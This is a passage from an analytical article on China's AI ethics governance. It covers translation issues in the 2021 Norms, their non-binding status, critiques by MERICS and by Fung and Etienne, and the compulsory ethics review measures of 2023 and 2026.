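The other problem is in Article 10, which in the centre's translation tells researchers and developers to "consciously carry out self-censorship" (自我审查). That sounds like an order to keep quiet about politically awkward findings. The Chinese term can mean self-censorship, because 审查 covers both examination and censorship. But it appears here between self-restraint and self-management, in a sentence about building ethics into technology, so "self-review" is almost certainly right. The centre translates 伦理审查 as "ethics review"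 three articles later. A foreign critic who quotes "self-censorship" as proof that the committee wanted to silence researchers would be relying on a bad translation.

CSET's version also contains a mistake. It gives people the right to "terminate" an AI system, but the Chinese verb, 中止, means to suspend it, so an operator could repair a faulty system and switch it on again. The mistake is easy to make because 终止, the word for "terminate", is pronounced the same way.

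### Legal status

The Norms took effect the day they were published. Under Article 23, the committee interprets them and guides their implementation, and under Article 25, it should revise them as AI and society change. CSET pointed out that the committee specified no means of enforcing the Norms and no punishment for breaking them.

Some of the wording nonetheless resembles a statute. Suppliers "must not" (不得) use data monopolies to disrupt competition, and users are under a "strict ban" (严禁) on endangering national security. A court or regulator can punish these acts only where a law also forbids them, because the Norms themselves are not enforceable.

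Databases of AI policy classify the Norms differently. AGORA lists them as "proposed" and "not yet enacted", with a warning that they may still change. Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted* (2021) records them as adopted on 25 September 2021. The OECD policy database's entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, lists them as active and non-binding.

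The OECD's description is the most accurate. AGORA's label would suit a draft awaiting approval, but the committee had finished the Norms and put them into force. The label also conflicts with AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which lists the Principles as "enacted", although the same committee published both texts and neither is a law. The label is most likely an error, because a second editor had not yet checked the summary and tags of the entry on the Norms. Anyone who used the database to count China's AI rules would include the Principles but miss the Norms, which are longer.

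AGORA also describes the Norms as applying mainly to the private sector "rather than the government". This is defensible by number of articles, since 13 of the 18 specific requirements are about research, supply and use. But the other five are for managers, and they include an article on the abuse of official power that a reader relying on AGORA's description would miss.

The Norms' vagueness could be defended on the grounds that they have to cover chatbots, cars and cameras alike, and that precise tests belong in narrower documents. Article 24 supports this defence, because in it the committee invites government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms, though the invitation is voluntary and has no deadline. Among later documents, the ethics review rules that MIIT and nine other departments issued in 2026 echo the Norms most clearly. According to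 Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, which are three of the six headings in Article 3.

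## Reception, criticism and the move to binding rules

A year after the committee published the Principles, its chairman, Xue Lan, told Yicai Global that they had attracted much public attention, that more AI companies had released internal policies based on them, and that the international community had recognised them. He named no company and gave no figures. "Recognised" is also vague, since it could mean only that people abroad had read the text.

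MERICS lists Baidu, Tencent and Megvii as Chinese companies with such policies, and considers Tencent's the most detailed. But Tencent issued its principles in 2018, before the committee existed, so they cannot be a result of the committee's work. Good evidence for Xue's claim would be a company that changed a product or procedure after June 2019 and cited the Principles as its reason.

MERICS also found that few companies had turned their principles into procedures. Megvii, one of the few, had an ethics committee that could investigate whistleblower complaints and make recommendations to the board, but MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

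Xue himself did not think companies had done enough. He wanted them to collect less data and more strictly protect the data they already held, and he expected this to win them more users.

### Conflicting incentives

MERICS published its report shortly before the Norms, when the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 was, in the report's words, "soon-to-be finalized". The report's criticism therefore applies to the Principles and the other texts of that period.

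The main criticism is that those meant to follow the principles have strong reasons not to. Companies want to avoid a backlash from regulators and the public, but safeguards take time and money. MERICS also points out that companies have made ethical pledges while selling the police facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities. A firm that refused such a contract on ethical grounds would offend a large customer that also regulates it.

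The government also has conflicting incentives. It wants to protect citizens from companies that misuse their data, but it uses AI for mass surveillance, including of Uighurs in Xinjiang. According to MERICS, the data protection rules at the time restricted companies but left the state almost free to collect and use personal data for public security.

MERICS concedes that the gap between ethical principles and practice is not unique to China, and that Chinese scholars who study AI ethics genuinely want AI to benefit humanity. But it advises European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's rhetoric on AI ethics with great caution. Public pressure has had some effect. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and he won. His case was against a business, so the victory fits MERICS's view that Chinese citizens have much better protection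 against businesses than against the state.

### Shared words, different meanings

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the committee's eight principles with the seven requirements of the European Union's expert group on AI. The two lists share many words, but Fung and Etienne concluded that the groups often meant different things by them.

Privacy is their clearest example. In Europe, it includes protection from the state as well as from companies. They interpret the Chinese principle as directed only at companies and criminals, with the state keeping full access to personal data. On fairness, the Europeans worried about discrimination against particular people, for example because of sex, ethnicity or disability, whereas the committee also wanted to narrow the gaps between regions and help whole industries modernise.

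Fung and Etienne attribute these differences to culture and history. They trace the Chinese principles to a Confucian tradition in which a competent government guides society towards harmony, and the European ones to the Enlightenment and a fear of the state learned under totalitarianism. They argue that this is why the Europeans set limits that developers must not cross, while the committee described an ideal to work towards.

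This last contrast is real but smaller than they suggest. They cite the demand to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" as a sign of the softer Chinese approach, but those words appear only in China Daily's English translation. Their other example, that developers should "continuously improve" transparency, does match the Chinese.

They also write that the Chinese approach is about what AI is doing now, not what it might become. This description overlooks the sentence on "more advanced AI" at the end of the Principles, but it fits the Norms, which have no such sentence.

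Fung and Etienne agree with MERICS on the facts about privacy but disagree about how Chinese citizens feel. Fung and Etienne think that people readily accept the state's access to their data because they trust their government, much as children accept that their parents look after their affairs. They cite surveys in which Chinese respondents reported high trust in AI and in the government. But people may be reluctant to criticise the authorities in a survey, and someone who trusts the government in general can still object to a camera outside her flat. MERICS cites the fierce attacks by social media users on Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, after he said in 2018 that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience.

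### Too little soft law?

Two Chinese researchers have made nearly the opposite complaint to MERICS's. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, argue that China relies too much on binding law and too little on principles and standards. (Their article is in 科技导报, a journal whose name is easy to confuse with Science and Technology Daily, 科技日报.)

They collected 42 policy texts from January 2017 to April 2024, mainly from the websites of Party and government bodies. They then classified each text by hand, in two rounds, according to its subject, the people it addressed and the type of document it was:

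| Type of document | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 22 | 52.38% |
| Plans and opinions | 9 | 21.43% |
| Standards and norms | 6 | 14.29% |
| Principles and initiatives | 5 | 11.90% |

Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang worry that heavy regulation raises the cost of compliance and discourages innovation. They want more self-regulation for fast-moving fields such as generative AI, along with "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision. But for uses like biometric identification and public surveillance, they recommend a dedicated AI law with criminal liability for the abuse of data.

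The count is useful, but it does not show that soft law is underused. One law can have more effect than five sets of principles, and nobody knows the right proportion. The researchers did not measure compliance costs or innovation. They searched mainly official websites, so they probably missed most of the codes that companies and industry associations wrote for themselves, which are also soft law. Their categories are debatable too, because they count the Norms as a standard, although the Norms are much closer to the Principles than to a technical standard.

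Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang also found, to the committee's credit, that the Norms were among only 10 of the 42 texts that addressed the users of AI. They consider the other texts' neglect of users a serious gap, because people harmed by an algorithm still have few ways to demand an explanation or sue together. They propose a committee of users with the right to object to automated decisions.

### The general review rules of 2023

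While scholars debated soft law, the government was making ethics review compulsory. In ethics review, a committee examines a research or development project and can demand changes or refuse approval. Hospitals have long done this for medical experiments. On 8 October 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including the science commission of the Central Military Commission, published trial measures that extended ethics review to science and technology in general.

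The 2023 measures cover research on animals and on people, including research that uses people's personal data. They also cover other projects that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. According to the ministry's text, organisations that work on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically "sensitive" areas.

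The measures came into force on 1 December 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, told its clients that China's earlier documents on science ethics had mostly been general guidance, without rules that organisations could apply. Companies now had to consider setting up their own ethics committees.

### The AI review rules of 2026

MIIT and nine other departments, including the science ministry, adopted separate trial measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published them in early April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation of the final text.

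The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Probably only those working in sensitive areas must set up an AI ethics committee, because the relevant article of the measures refers back to the 2023 measures, which limit the requirement to them. Geopolitechs, however, writes that any of these organisations must do so if they develop AI. An organisation without a suitable committee can instead pay an outside "service centre" to do the review.

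If the measures apply to the company's chatbot for answering questions about medicines, the project leader has to apply for approval and describe the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the intended users. She also has to submit an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and between them they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it. If it rejects the project, she has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

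The committee must review approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks have changed. Projects with no more risk than everyday life can go through a simpler procedure with two reviewers.

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, whom a provincial authority or a central government department selects:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
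- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The medicine chatbot might avoid this step if it only gives information, but probably not if it prescribes drugs without a pharmacist. The second category is at least as much about political control as about ethics. According to the note accompanying CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, reviewers were to confirm that AI did not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

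None of the three categories covers a model merely because it is very capable in general, so a laboratory that trained a system far more capable than today's would need the second review only if the system also fitted one of them. Even then, the experts' review may be unnecessary if other rules, such as those on generative AI, already require the system to be registered or approved and include ethical requirements.

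### The criteria and the Norms

Reviewers have to consider six subjects, and five of them correspond to basic norms in Article 3 of the Norms:

| Norms (2021) | Review criterion (2026) | What reviewers check, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Human well-being | Whether risks and benefits are in balance |
| Fairness and justice | Fairness and justice | Choice of training data, measures against bias |
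| Controllability and trustworthiness | Controllability and trustworthiness | Whether users can intervene, emergency plans |
| Privacy and security | Privacy protection | Safeguards in collecting, storing and using data |
| Responsibility | Accountability and traceability | Logs that record data, algorithms and models |
| Ethical literacy | No criterion | Separate articles encourage education |
| A duty of developers, not a basic norm | Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks |

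The criteria are somewhat more practical than the Norms. For instance, a reviewer can ask an engineer for the logs. But many of the criteria depend on words like "reasonable" and "sufficient", and there is still no maximum error rate for a medicine chatbot.

The wording on control has also changed. Under the Norms, "humans" could suspend an AI system at any time. Reviewers in 2026 ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. The newer wording specifies that users should have control, but makes it less clear that they must be able to stop the system. The criteria omit the right to refuse an AI service, which was new in 2021.

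The headings of the 2026 measures resemble those of the Norms, but Article 1 mentions neither the Norms nor the Principles. It lists as the measures' basis the Science and Technology Progress Law, a 2022 policy document on science ethics, the 2023 measures and unspecified "other" rules. Fairness, privacy and accountability are in most international lists of AI principles, so the drafters could have taken them from many places. The pairing of "controllable" with "trustworthy" is more distinctive, and makes some influence from the Norms likely.

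Firmer evidence comes from Chongqing, a city of over 30 million people. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau (2024) lists the Norms among the documents that its ethics review guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, are based on. The guidelines also extend review to the "management, research and development, supply and use" of AI, the four activities in the Norms. At least one local government has thus built soft law into an official procedure, as the committee had hoped.

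The 2025 draft of the national measures included respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability in its list of principles. The 2026 final text omits both from the list and adds privacy and security, although accountability remains one of the six review criteria.

### How binding the review is

Unlike the Norms, the 2026 measures create duties that authorities can enforce. A committee can stop a project, and organisations must register their committees on a national platform and report on their work every year.

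However, the measures contain no penalties of their own, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Authorities have to punish violations under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company that skips the review can therefore be punished only if one of these laws covers its case.

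A more basic weakness is that most companies will review themselves. The company appoints the committee, pays for it and loses money if it rejects a profitable product. The measures require the company to let the committee work independently, but an employee who votes against her boss's favourite project may still worry about her career. The outside experts guard against this, but only for the three kinds of project on the list. The measures also do not require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders will find it hard to tell a strict committee from a lenient one.

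The case for self-review is that a government office could not examine every AI project in China within 30 days, and that a company's own staff understand its systems best. Small companies can also use a service centre, which may be more willing to reject a project, though it too depends on its customers for business.

Geopolitechs writes in its commentary on the measures that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, and that ride-hailing and food delivery platforms must let humans override their algorithms. Neither requirement is in the articles it translated, though they may come from other rules.

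### What Science and Technology Daily reported

Science and Technology Daily's English edition covered the measures on 18 April 2026, two weeks after the announcement. Yao called them a "guideline" that "recommends" a review of six aspects, so foreign readers could easily have concluded that the review was voluntary. The article does not mention that many organisations must set up committees or that a committee can reject a project.

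The word "guideline" probably came from Xinhua, which had used it on 3 April. Yao's sentence about supporting innovation in ethics review and using technical measures to prevent risks is also almost identical to Xinhua's. The article adds an interview with Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, who said that the new rules filled gaps in the review of AI. He wanted companies and universities to develop "hard tech" for ethics, such as explainable AI and tools that detect deepfakes. Yao does not mention the Principles, the Norms or the committee, though readers might have wanted to know how the new criteria related to the old ones.

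The newspaper was more specific in August, when it covered a text from the ministry that supervises it. 刘 (2026), in *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究*, reported on new ethical guidelines for research on AI that interprets medical images, such as X-rays and ultrasound scans. Researchers must not pass off synthetic images as those of real patients, or use them to exaggerate how well a model performs. Reviewers should check whether a model's performance gets worse after its release. A hospital could apply these rules much more easily than the committee's general call to avoid bias. Like the newspaper's April coverage, the article does not criticize the text.

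### From the science ministry to MIIT

The science ministry set up the committee in 2019 and led the review measures of 2023, but MIIT led the AI measures of 2026. Under Article 29, the science ministry coordinates the overall supervision of science ethics, and MIIT is responsible for AI ethics together with other departments. MIIT also has the power to interpret the measures.

The government has not given a reason in the measures. One likely explanation is that AI had become a large industry, and MIIT is the ministry for industry. Much of the text covers matters that suit the ministry, including technical standards, certification and help for small companies. MIIT also knows the companies that have to carry out the reviews, but a ministry responsible for an industry's growth may be reluctant to slow it down.

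MIIT has also taken charge of implementing the measures. In May 2026 it started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that already had national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), which gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the programme. By late August MIIT was organising reviews in several cities, according to Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The same report mentions a recent action plan on the international governance of AI ethics.

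The science ministry is still active in the field. It published the guidelines on medical images, but the medical branch of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote them, not the body that wrote the Principles and the Norms.

It is unclear whether Xue's committee is still active. It has no role in the 2026 measures. In an interview that April, *推动完善人工智能全球治理*, People's Daily (2026) introduced Xue only as the head of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University. In July the Shanghai news service Knews also introduced him by his Tsinghua posts, and connected him with China's AI principles and ethical norms. These introductions are weak evidence that the committee has stopped working, because newspapers often leave out a professor's secondary positions.
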